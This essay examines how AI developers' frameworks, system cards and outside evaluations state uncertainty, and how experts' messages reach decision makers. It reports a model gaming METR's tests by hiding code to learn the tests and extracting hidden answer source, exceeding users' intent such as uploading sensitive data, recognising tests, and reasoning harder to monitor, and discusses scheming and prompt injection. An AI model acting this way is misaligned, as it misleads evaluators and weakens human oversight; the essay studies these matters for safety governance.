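In a safety framework, a company makes promises about its future models, which may include stopping until the required safeguards are ready. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that a California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, since a promise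 to act "as appropriate" is hard to violate.

In a risk report, a developer judges how much danger its models pose and gives its reasons. The report can cover models that only the developer's own staff use. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note that SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and that the EU's code of practice asks for a description of how each model has been used. Neither specifies what information the developer must give. Charnock and colleagues would ask, among other things, what share of changes to a training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make the model fool its monitors. They would let companies give the sensitive details only to regulators and trusted outsiders. They concede that a regulator might still dislike what it reads,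 so companies would still have a motive to say little.

Among official documents, a safety case commits a company to the most, because it states a claim and the argument for it, and critics can attack either. The argument is usually that the model can't cause a particular harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model wouldn't try to cause it. If the company relies on the model's lack of ability, it may need a new case for the next model.

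### "Cannot rule out"

In August 2026, shortly before it classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in hacking, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. Taken literally, this statement carries almost no information, because no number of clean tests can show that a failure rate is zero, and a careful company could therefore say the same about nearly any danger. It is informative only because OpenAI sometimes says the opposite, as it had about Sol the month before.

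OpenAI tested Sol by giving it a lot of computing power to attack widely used, well-protected software. Sol produced no working exploit of critical severity against any of the projects in their standard configurations. OpenAI called this a "rule out" and extended it to Terra and Luna because they are less capable. But in the same chapter, OpenAI called its evaluations a lower bound, as it later did for Astra. Ruling out a danger therefore also requires an argument that more effort would have failed.

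OpenAI can begin to make that argument because it saw where Sol got stuck. The model found credible weaknesses but was poor at judging which ones deserved more work and at turning a crash into a usable attack. Knowing where it struggled is better evidence than a score of zero alone. But a skilled human partner might remove that bottleneck, and OpenAI gives no probability that a better-equipped team would have got further.

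A decision maker who hears "cannot rule out" might think of a 1% chance or a 60% chance. Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out this problem in Google DeepMind's framework in their paper *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They write that if the company means a particular level of confidence by the phrase, it could easily state that level.

### Words with and without numbers

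OpenAI defines High and Critical, but the definitions leave room for judgement. For example, the definition of Critical in hacking refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and experts could reasonably disagree about how many systems that requires and which ones count as hardened.

OpenAI gives numerical thresholds for biology. It ran three tests for the Critical level, and Sol scored below the threshold on each. On one of them, predicting how well altered virus shells would package their contents, Sol scored 0.529 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI calls the thresholds indicative, and it set this one "preliminarily", using guidance from internal and external experts. An executive told only that Sol is "below Critical" in biology would not know that the threshold is provisional or how close Sol came to it.

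Claims about rates can be just as hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that Sol goes beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor, "though absolute rates remain low". Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives a figure from a chart in the system card. In simulated replays of coding tasks by OpenAI's staff, about 0.25%, or one in 400, ended with an action that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. If its work resembled OpenAI's, a company that gave the model 10,000 such tasks a day could expect about 25 of these actions daily, so a rate that seems low to a single user may not seem low to the company.

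Anthropic also uses words to rate the risk that a model's misalignment leads to serious harm. It rated this risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for the later Opus 5.5. The change matters because it means the company became less confident between the two releases. But a board member can't tell from the words alone whether the estimate doubled or rose tenfold, and "low" sounds reassuring to someone who never saw the earlier rating. Giving even a wide range of probabilities would help, as would stating the main reason for the change.

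### Caveats that stayed in the body

OpenAI opened the GPT-5.6 card with the six most important things to know, which are probably all that many busy readers will see. It included some bad news among them, reporting Sol's greater tendency to exceed its instructions in the first point and accepting in the fifth that people will find new jailbreaks.

OpenAI states the fourth point more confidently than the evidence supports. It explains that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, and that it designed its safeguards so that they "will still stop the model from allowing severe harm" even if an attacker completes one step. This is reasonable as a design goal, but a hurried reader could easily take it as a guarantee. In the body of the document, OpenAI describes the same safeguards as making prohibited activity "more difficult, uncertain, and detectable", which is a claim about rates.

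But the body also reports that Sol gave unsafe answers 5.7% of the time on prompts about the most severe biological dangers, compared with 4.2% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls this a slight regression but left it out of the six points. The test covers the model's own refusals without the monitors around it, so it doesn't show that the whole system became weaker. Still, the result is a reason to want evidence about the other layers.

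Several caveats from outside testers also appear only in the body, which reports the testers' results fairly. UK AISI found no confirmed case of Sol sabotaging safety research unprompted, but advised caution because the model sometimes recognised the test and the scenarios were limited in scope. Apollo Research found that Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, against 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI relayed the warning that the lower rate might mean Sol was less aware of being tested, or only that its awareness was harder to see.

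### One measurement and three answers

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests how well AI agents handle long tasks, reported the outside result with the most unusual caveat. The group summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. A 50% time horizon of two hours means the model succeeds half the time at software tasks that would take a skilled person two hours.

METR could not produce a reliable figure for Sol because the model cheated too often. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. In some tasks, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

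The measured time horizon can depend on how testers score attempts in which the model cheats. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task that takes a person 20 hours. It succeeds honestly in two, fails honestly in two and cheats in six. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 20% and the time horizon must be shorter than 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80% and the horizon must be longer than 20 hours. If the testers discard the six attempts that involved cheating, the rate is 50% and the horizon is exactly 20 hours, based on four attempts.

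None of these rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure ignores the chance that the model could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts sounds neutral, but it left METR with no data at all for several of the long tasks that would have told it the most. Its three estimates were far apart:

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
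|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement, including the one that followed its usual method.

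It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. The judgement may well be correct, but it is less independent than a measurement would have been. It also doesn't cover the claim in OpenAI's card that Sol is below High, the level under Critical. OpenAI based that claim on its own tests.

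METR also disclosed that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR said both sides informally understood that the review was only about confidential material, and that the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

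### How others reported it

OpenAI kept the main caveat in its card, that METR had found an unusually high rate of cheating and did not consider the result robust. It also mentioned that METR's overall judgement drew on information from OpenAI, but it gave none of the three figures. Omitting them stops anyone from quoting 11.3 hours as a fact, but also hides how badly the measurement failed. OpenAI added a more favorable explanation, that the cheating might reflect better instruction following and training for persistence. It left METR's result out of the six opening points, although it states in the same introduction, without qualification, that no GPT-5.6 model reaches High in self-improvement.

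The press also kept the caveat. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, gave all three estimates, the very wide interval and METR's warning. eWEEK put the problem in its headline, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* and Transformer both gave the lowest and highest figures and reported that METR trusted neither. A German article, *GPT-5.6 Sol schummelt*, took its account from The Decoder, including the same two figures.

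Even careful writers compared models using figures they warned were unreliable. The Decoder called the figures barely usable and then put "Mythos still leads" in a subheading, comparing Sol with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon was at least 16 hours. That ranking holds only if cheating counts as failure. The Mythos figure is also uncertain, since only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long. Transformer likewise placed the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 before explaining why nobody should trust it. This suggests that calling a figure "not robust" will not stop people from using it. It may be safer for advisers to say first that the measurement failed, and to give the figures only as evidence of how badly it failed.

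The Decoder, Transformer and Buntz conveyed two other caveats less well. All three described METR as independent without mentioning OpenAI's right to approve the post. The Decoder and Buntz also reported METR's reassuring judgement without explaining that it relied partly on OpenAI's own scores.

METR found Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported it, and so would probably notice something worse. But METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. Ten weeks later OpenAI released Astra, which drew fewer flags for misbehaviour and whose reasoning was harder to monitor. A director who remembered only that METR was reassured about Sol would probably have found the fewer flags even more reassuring, which is the opposite of what METR advised.

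The measurement problem remains. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in the full title of another METR post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Marks for the frameworks

System cards describe existing models. To find out what companies promise about future ones, Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave quotations and reasons for all 780 marks and weighted the criteria differently in the total.

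Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%. They call this the peer ceiling, and it helps to separate what companies can't yet do from what most of them haven't promised.

| Part of the framework | Median mark | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
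| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding possible risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: how much risk is acceptable, and how to measure it | 17% | 39% |

Even the highest score for analysis was low, which suggests that the knowledge is missing, or at least that the whole industry lacks it. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it set thresholds using words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has thought of yet.

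The governance marks are harder to excuse, because appointing someone doesn't take a scientific breakthrough. The median mark for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and three others got 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven of the twelve companies scored nothing for involving internal auditors. Many frameworks leave it unclear who makes the final decision or who could veto it, so a safety researcher might not learn from her own company's framework whom she has to persuade.

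Governance also covers risk culture, which includes promises to protect staff who speak up. Stelling and colleagues graded whether a commitment exists on paper, so a company may score well for a promise it doesn't keep, or poorly because its framework doesn't mention the good protection it gives critics.

The grading has other weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that some of the marks are matters of judgement. They also took their ideal from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos is one of the graders, so a company that disagreed with the proposal would lose marks for it. AI risk management is also young, so low marks against the standards of aviation may be natural at this stage. These weaknesses have little effect on the comparison with the peer ceiling, because at least one developer had already made each promise in that ceiling.

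### The charge of unreasonable confidence

Collman, Rogero and Brewer are harsher, arguing that the companies imply more knowledge than they have. They examined five frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They wrote for a series by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about advanced AI, though the series presents its authors' own views.

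In their most useful exercise, Collman and colleagues took sentences from the frameworks and inserted the words needed to state uncertainty honestly. Where Anthropic wrote that its baseline ASL-2 safeguards were appropriate for all its current models, they added "we believe". Where Google DeepMind described how it would treat models that "pose" severe risks, they changed this to models that the company assesses to pose them. In practice, a rule for dangerous models does nothing about a dangerous model that passed the tests, and Collman and colleagues found that none of the frameworks adequately accounted for that kind of error.

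They also object to the way companies list risks one by one, because a framework may deal well with every danger on its list and leave out the one that matters. Their example is from Anthropic, which wrote that it did not yet understand highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments. Elsewhere in the same framework, Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that no threat it had left unevaluated posed a substantial risk. It would be hard to make that case about a danger it did not yet understand.

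As a remedy, Collman and colleagues ask companies to publish their estimates of the total risk, how reliable their safeguards are and how often their tests miss a danger, along with the level of risk they would accept. They point out that NASA often publishes both its estimated chance of catastrophic failure and the threshold at which it would stop. A company could object that any such number for AI would be a guess, and that a senator might mistake a guess of 2% for a measurement. Collman and colleagues answer that companies already make this guess whenever they decide to continue, and that critics can't examine it until somebody writes it down. This seems right for advice to executives, who can ask where a number came from. False precision is a greater danger in a public document, since people can soon repeat a number without its warning, as happened with METR's figure of 11.3 hours.

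Collman and colleagues suspect that companies avoid numbers because an honest estimate would frighten investors and legislators. That is plausible, but the frameworks don't prove it, since companies that didn't know the risk would produce similar documents. Some of the criticism is also out of date. OpenAI has replaced its 2023 framework and says in its recent cards that test results are a lower bound, though its use of "rule out" for Sol shows that the old habit persists.

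### Safety cases and the promise to pause

The obvious alternative is to let a company continue only if it can show that the risk is very low. Some AI safety researchers doubt that any company could do this soon for a model as capable as the best human experts. It would have to show that the most capable state hackers couldn't steal the model. It would also have to deal with scheming, in which a model behaves well to gain trust while it pursues other aims. Good behaviour in tests is poor evidence against scheming.

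Suppose a company wants to show that the chance of catastrophe is below 0.25%, and unusually favourable evidence has lowered its estimate of the chance of scheming to 3%. If scheming would otherwise lead to catastrophe, the company must still show an auditor that its safeguards would prevent eleven out of twelve catastrophes, even though the model may be trying to get around them. A researcher may be convinced that a model is probably safe and still be unable to write an argument that a hostile reader would accept.

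A company could aim for a weaker claim, such as a risk below 5%. This is more achievable, but sceptics ask what the company would do if the safety case failed. If it would release the model anyway, the safety case is really a risk assessment, and testers would do better to look for evidence of danger that outsiders can understand.

Whether a company would stop is therefore at least as important as how well it argues. Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put required safeguards in place. Collman and colleagues noticed that it had already dropped an earlier commitment to plan its finances around a possible pause. Anthropic rewrote the framework in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped the pledge to pause and would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

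The argument for that condition is that one company stopping alone doesn't stop the others. If careful developers fall behind, less careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to study the most capable models and influence how others use them. Many people who worry about AI risk accept this argument, so the change is not in itself evidence that Anthropic stopped caring about safety.

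But every company can make the same argument about its competitors. Stelling and colleagues had warned that standards could weaken across the industry when developers measure their risk against their competitors'. The change also makes the company's own safety team less sure what its findings will lead to. Under the old pledge, a team that reported inadequate safeguards knew what the company was supposed to do. Now the consequence depends partly on how far ahead the company is, which the team has no special ability to judge and executives may see differently.

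### Uncertainty worded for governments

The International AI Safety Report is written for governments by people who are not selling an AI model. More than 100 experts contributed, including people nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

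This wording presents the absence of proof as a problem with risks either way, whereas companies tend to present it as a reason to continue with precautions. Bengio and colleagues are also plainer about testing than most system cards. They write that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before a model's release, and they include this among the key developments at the front of the report, where a minister might see it.

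Official documents also rely on the phrase "could not rule out". According to these documents, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The phrase is somewhat informative here because it comes with the harm, the kind of user and the companies' response, though not a probability.

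Bengio and colleagues write that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or stop, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically. They used forecasting research to make the scenarios in this edition more specific. The list is honest, but a legislator could use it to support almost any bill, since a law that suits a plateau would be far too weak for a dramatic acceleration. Bengio and colleagues also make no policy recommendations. This probably helps so many countries work on one document, but it leaves the hardest step, deciding what to do about the evidence, to people with less technical knowledge.

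### Testing whether the decision maker understands

Even a perfectly worded document fails if the person who acts on it doesn't understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that this is becoming more likely, because companies review documents under greater time pressure and AI can now write a coherent safety case that no human has thought through. In the past, a good safety case showed that at least the people who wrote it understood the system.

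Under the proposed remedy, the experts first write down why the available understanding is good enough for the decision, including which simplifications they used and why these are close enough to the truth. The decision maker then completes a Personal Understanding Statement, a small safety case whose main claim is that she understands enough to make this particular decision.

She has to support the claim for each of four things: the argument that the system is safe, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and the way people have framed the decision. For each, she must show that she can explain it, reason about it, predict from it, challenge it and revise her view. For example, an examiner could test whether a chief executive had understood the problem or only memorised the figure by asking what would happen to the 11.3 hours in METR's result if cheating counted as success.

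The statement also includes a register of what the decision maker does not understand and whether it matters. For Astra, she might write that she doesn't know how much of the fall in flagged misbehaviour came from reasoning that was harder to read, and that this matters because she is relying on the fall. She can also record unease she can't yet justify, which Barrett and colleagues treat as a clue to a missing objection. The register could make candid advice easier to give, because experts who raise a limit would be helping their boss fill in a form instead of interrupting an argument for release, as they usually do now.

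Keeping a register would also make it harder for an executive to claim, after an accident, that nobody had told her about a limit she had listed herself. That is good for accountability, but it also gives her lawyers a reason to advise her to keep the register short.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an invented robotics company that was deciding whether an AI agent should write the code for robots that work near people. They acted out the roles themselves, starting from a published Google DeepMind safety case about scheming. They also applied the method to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, to test it under much greater uncertainty. Justifying their understanding led them to change the imaginary system and the decision as well as the safety case. They count these changes as a success.

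The trial shows that people who already know the method can fill in the documents. It is much weaker evidence about a chief executive with a release date to meet, who may resent the exam or learn to pass it without understanding more. Barrett and colleagues devised tests for all four subjects and all five abilities, but nobody has taken them yet.

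## Experiments on how experts' messages are received

Nobody has yet tried Barrett and colleagues' exam on real decision makers, but researchers have run controlled experiments on simpler questions about how people respond to expert advice. In these experiments, researchers randomly assign people to receive different messages, so if the groups respond differently, the message is the likely cause.

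These experiments variously measure whether a message interests people, improves their understanding, changes how much they trust its source, or leads them to act. A message can succeed at one of these without succeeding at the others. For example, a senator could attend a briefing on AI and think highly of the expert, but misremember the risk and vote as he would have anyway.

### Getting a legislator's attention

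In the experiment closest to AI safety advice, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to e-mail all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). They wrote six messages and sent them out at random. Some told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. Others gave neutral facts about AI with a fact sheet. A control group received only basic background on the think tank and a link to its website. Schiff and Schiff measured interest by counting who clicked on the material and who signed up for or attended a webinar for legislators.

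Stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the control message, and facts did about as well. The 30% is a relative increase, so if 10 in 100 legislators had responded to the control message, 13 would have responded to a story. Schiff and Schiff's summary gives no margin of error, so it is unclear how close the results for stories and facts really were. Whether a message stressed the economy or ethics made little difference in either party. Legislators responded much more in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, which means those with the least access to expertise were the least likely to respond.

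A click shows that a legislator, or perhaps an assistant, was curious, but not that anyone understood the material or changed their mind. The e-mails went out about a year before the release of ChatGPT, when few people were competing for legislators' attention on AI. The similar response from both parties may not last. Later events had cast doubt on the early agreement over AI, so Schiff (2025), in *How new issues become polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators to examine how partisanship takes hold on new issues.

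Stories have a mixed record in studies that measure more than attention. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories can reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies. Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023), in *The narrative of policy change*, found that a story can strengthen people's belief that the government responds to citizens. In their online experiment with about 6,000 people, learning about a new climate law raised this belief by only 0.07 standard deviations, while a short fictional film about the campaign behind such a law raised it by 0.5, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 69th. The film also increased donations to lobbying groups by 19%, whereas the information alone had no effect on climate advocacy.

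Other climate stories had no measurable effect. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) compared a factual climate report with letters from an imagined person or child in the future. Among 1,654 participants, the letters changed support for climate policy by −0.01 and −0.05 points on a seven-point scale. The 95% confidence intervals reached no higher than 0.18, so any benefit over the report was probably no larger than that. Banerjee and Momsen (2025) found that an unscientific style changed people's beliefs about climate more than a scientific one, but neither style nor content significantly changed their behavior.

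A safety researcher can reasonably open a briefing with a story, such as how GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code during a test. She would then need to say how often such things happen, because one vivid case doesn't show that.

### Briefings that change what officials do

Lobbyists' and campaigners' records of their briefings are poor evidence of influence because legislators who accept a meeting usually care about the subject already. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026) reports the support the campaign group won from British parliamentarians, but it has the same weakness because the group did not choose at random whom to brief.

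The political scientist Adam Zelizer ran an experiment on briefings while working for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, in a Southern US state. He describes it in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and met about 75 legislators, briefing each on four bills picked at random. This came to about 300 briefings, so for a typical bill he could compare about 19 legislators he had briefed with 56 he had not. The Niskanen Center presented his findings as an optimistic account of lawmakers. His thesis, *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018), also examines cues and group deliberation, which are other ways legislators learn about a bill. Zelizer came from a caucus inside the legislature, an advantage that an AI researcher from a company or a campaign would not have.

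The best evidence that research can change a policy comes from Brazil. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, studied 1,818 mayors at a national convention in 2016. They invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local instructor explained, without jargon or statistical tables, what the letters say and how much they had raised tax payments in earlier trials. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the towns to ask whether they were sending reminders.

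About 32% of towns in the control group were doing so. Hjort and colleagues estimate that attending the session raised this figure by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3. The 95% interval runs from about zero to 21 points, so the true effect could be large or close to zero. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, so the invitation must have raised adoption by roughly 4 points across everyone invited (10.3 × 0.379 ≈ 3.9). An expert planning to brief a legislature should probably expect an effect closer to 4 points, because many of the people she invites won't turn up.

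The session also improved guesses about how well the letters work. More than a year later, they were 20% closer to the figure from the session than guesses in the control group. The towns' finance officials became more accurate too, though only the mayors were invited. The mayors had taken home a short printed summary, which may have helped them pass the information on.

However, Hjort and colleagues deliberately chose a policy that was cheap, easy and uncontroversial, and it was expected to bring in money. They also can't rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked as well.

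Elected officials also listen to their voters. *Encouraging politicians to act on climate* reports a field experiment in which local politicians in six Western countries were invited to a webinar on climate solutions. The experiment found that constituency opinion made them more responsive to what the public wanted. An expert who tells a senator what cannot be guaranteed may therefore be more persuasive if the senator's constituents are already asking about it.

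### How policymakers weigh new evidence

People who hear a new finding have to decide how far to move from what they already believed. Statisticians have a standard answer, Bayesian updating, in which more precise evidence gets more weight. If beliefs and evidence both follow a bell curve, the share of the distance that a person should move is

k = (uncertainty of the old belief)² / [(uncertainty of the old belief)² + (uncertainty of the new evidence)²]

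Suppose an executive thinks that a monitor misses 10% of attacks, with an uncertainty of 2 percentage points, and a new test finds 16%. If the test's uncertainty is also 2 points, the weight on the new result, k, is 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5, and his estimate should rise to 13%. If a small test has an uncertainty of 6 points, k is 4/(4 + 36) = 0.1, and his estimate should rise to only 10.6%. An executive who ignores the difference in precision will overreact to the small test, underreact to the more precise one, or both.

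In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested whether officials follow this rule. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at development banks and their workshops. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff who run aid programmes. Participants assigned probabilities to a range of effects that programmes such as school meals might have on enrolment. They then saw invented results that were randomly better or worse than their own estimate, with either narrow or wide confidence intervals, and gave their estimates again.

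Before seeing any evidence, the policymakers expected larger benefits than the researchers did and were more certain about them, although they knew less about the programmes. If AI executives are similar, a safety team will often present uncertain evidence to executives who are more confident than the team.

All the groups tended to give good news more weight than bad news. The odds that a person moved more than halfway towards the new result were about twice as high when it was better than expected. On another measure, people moved 17 percentage points further towards good news, with a standard error of 6. When Vivalt and Coville excluded people who had moved past the new result or away from it, the gap fell to 8 points and could have been chance. The evidence that people paid too little attention to confidence intervals is weaker still, since the effect was statistically significant in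 only one of three tests.

In an earlier experiment with 764 Brazilian officials, mainly mayors, Hjort and colleagues looked for the same preference for good news and did not find it. The officials moved their estimates about 31% of the way towards a disappointing result and 33% of the way towards an encouraging one. They took sample size into account, though less than Bayes' rule would require, and about a quarter of them didn't change their estimates at all. Because two careful experiments disagree, it would be unfair to assume that every executive gives more weight to good news.

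An average can hide people who ignore new evidence altogether. If executives move 30% of the way towards a warning on average, they may all have moved a little, or 30% of them may have accepted it fully while the rest dismissed it. In *State-Dependent Sticky Expectations*, Eva, Lamla and Pfajfar (2025) gave households in the United States and Germany professional inflation forecasts that seemed more or less precise. Greater precision mostly made people more likely to revise their expectations at all, and had less effect on how far they revised them. This suggests that when a safety lead adds caveats to a warning, the main risk is that her chief executive will ignore it altogether rather than give it slightly less weight.

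Vivalt and Coville also found that people responded more appropriately to precision when they saw a sample size than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval. An executive might find "no failures in 1,000 runs" easier to weigh than the 0.3% upper bound on the failure rate that follows from it, though giving both would be sensible.

Uncertainty also affected how people allocated money. In another part of the experiment, participants divided real funds between cash payments to families, school meals and further research, knowing that the experimenters would carry out one person's choice. People who saw wide confidence intervals for the cash programme gave it 8.4 percentage points less and gave research 5.7 points more. This is encouraging for advisers who have to say "we don't know yet", because some participants responded to uncertainty by putting more money into research.

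### What people hear in "very unlikely"

System cards and risk reports often describe risks in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments, has a table that assigns probabilities to such words. For example, "very likely" means a probability above 90%, and "unlikely" means one below 33%.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a large test of whether readers understand the IPCC's probability terms as the panel intends. Budescu and his colleagues collected nearly 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Each reader saw eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each expressed. Half of the test used the existing format, in which readers could consult a table defining the terms. The other half put the number next to the term every time, as in "very likely (greater than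 90%)".

In every sample, people read the probability terms as closer to 50% than the scientists meant, taking "very likely" as less likely and "very unlikely" as more likely. Putting numbers in the sentence brought people's interpretations closer to the official meanings and to one another, even across languages. Having the table of definitions available was not enough, so readers may also misread an AI company's risk levels if the company defines them in an appendix.

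The panel's choice of ranges was part of the problem. In a follow-up, Budescu and others built a new table from how Americans ordinarily use the four phrases and tested it on the answers from Australia and the UK. Around 40% of those answers fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones. Most answers still fell outside the new ranges, so better definitions can't replace numbers in the text.

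If readers of AI documents also interpret probability words as closer to 50% than the writer meant, this weakens both warnings and reassurances. A board member who reads that a safeguard is "very likely" to fail may imagine 70%, and one who reads that a catastrophe is "very unlikely" may imagine 15% when the company meant one in ten thousand. The participants were members of the public, and directors may be better with numbers, but they cannot know which number a company had in mind.

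### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experts sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make them look incompetent. The psychologist Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), which reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with nearly 6,000 people in total. Participants read a figure, such as an unemployment rate, either on its own or with a statement that it was uncertain.

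Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and in its source fell only slightly. Vague verbal statements, such as a warning that the true figure could be higher or lower, caused most of the fall, and numerical ranges caused less. A plausible reason is that a range shows somebody has measured the uncertainty, while a vague warning leaves readers to guess how large it is.

This helps an expert who can give a range, but many AI limits are harder to express. One of METR's ranges for Sol was too wide to be useful, and nobody has a range for the chance that a model recognised a test without saying so. A small loss of trust among news readers is also weak evidence of how an executive would react when choosing between two advisers, one of whom sounds certain.

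### Telling people that the adviser has an interest

When advisers have a stake in a decision, the usual remedy is to make them disclose it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this remedy in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had a better look suggested a value to them. Some advisers earned more when the participant's estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. Only some of the advisers who earned more from high estimates had to disclose this.

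Estimators who knew about the conflict of interest discounted the advice, but not by enough. Advisers who had to disclose the conflict exaggerated more than those who could keep it secret, perhaps to make up for the expected discount or because they felt that the estimators had been warned. The estimators ended up worse off with disclosure than without it. In the cheap-talk models, the listener knows the size of the bias and corrects for it exactly, but the estimators in the laboratory knew only that there was a bias and had to guess how much to subtract.

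An evaluator's disclosure is therefore more useful if it explains what to do about the conflict of interest. METR came close to doing this when it warned about OpenAI's right to approve METR's report on Sol. If a company says only that it paid for an outside test, the senator has to work out for himself how much less to trust the result.

Two newer sets of experiments are useful comparisons for the coin study, although they concern messages from AI models, not messages about AI safety. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100 and then read a message about it that was labeled as coming from an AI model, labeled as coming from a human policy expert, or not labeled. According to the title, the AI label did not make the message less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against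 AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a warning instead. Some participants saw a general warning before a conversation with a model that was trying to change their views, and others saw none. In one study, a third group also learned the model's specific motives. According to the title, the approach helped protect people.

Only the warning helped, possibly because it prepared readers for persuasion, whereas the label just identified the speaker. This explanation is tentative because no single experiment compared the two. The participants were also all members of the public, not executives or lawmakers.

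### One limit, written three ways

OpenAI's result on prompt injection is a convenient example for putting these findings to use. An attacker with 15 attempts had an estimated 8.5% chance of getting GPT-6 Astra to follow hidden instructions. A safety lead could report this to an executive in at least three ways:

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Words only | It is very unlikely that an attacker will get the agent to follow hidden instructions. |
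| Number only | An attacker has an 8.5% chance of getting the agent to follow hidden instructions. |
| Both, with the condition | It is very unlikely (8.5%, or about 1 in 12) that an attacker who makes 15 attempts will get the agent to follow hidden instructions. The estimate comes from 1,810 attacks by one testing firm, and attackers who know other tricks may do better. |

Using words without a number is the worst choice. "Very unlikely" is correct by the climate panel's table, where it means less than 10%, but the readers in Budescu's study would probably have put the figure higher and disagreed with one another. An executive might take the phrase to mean that the problem is solved.

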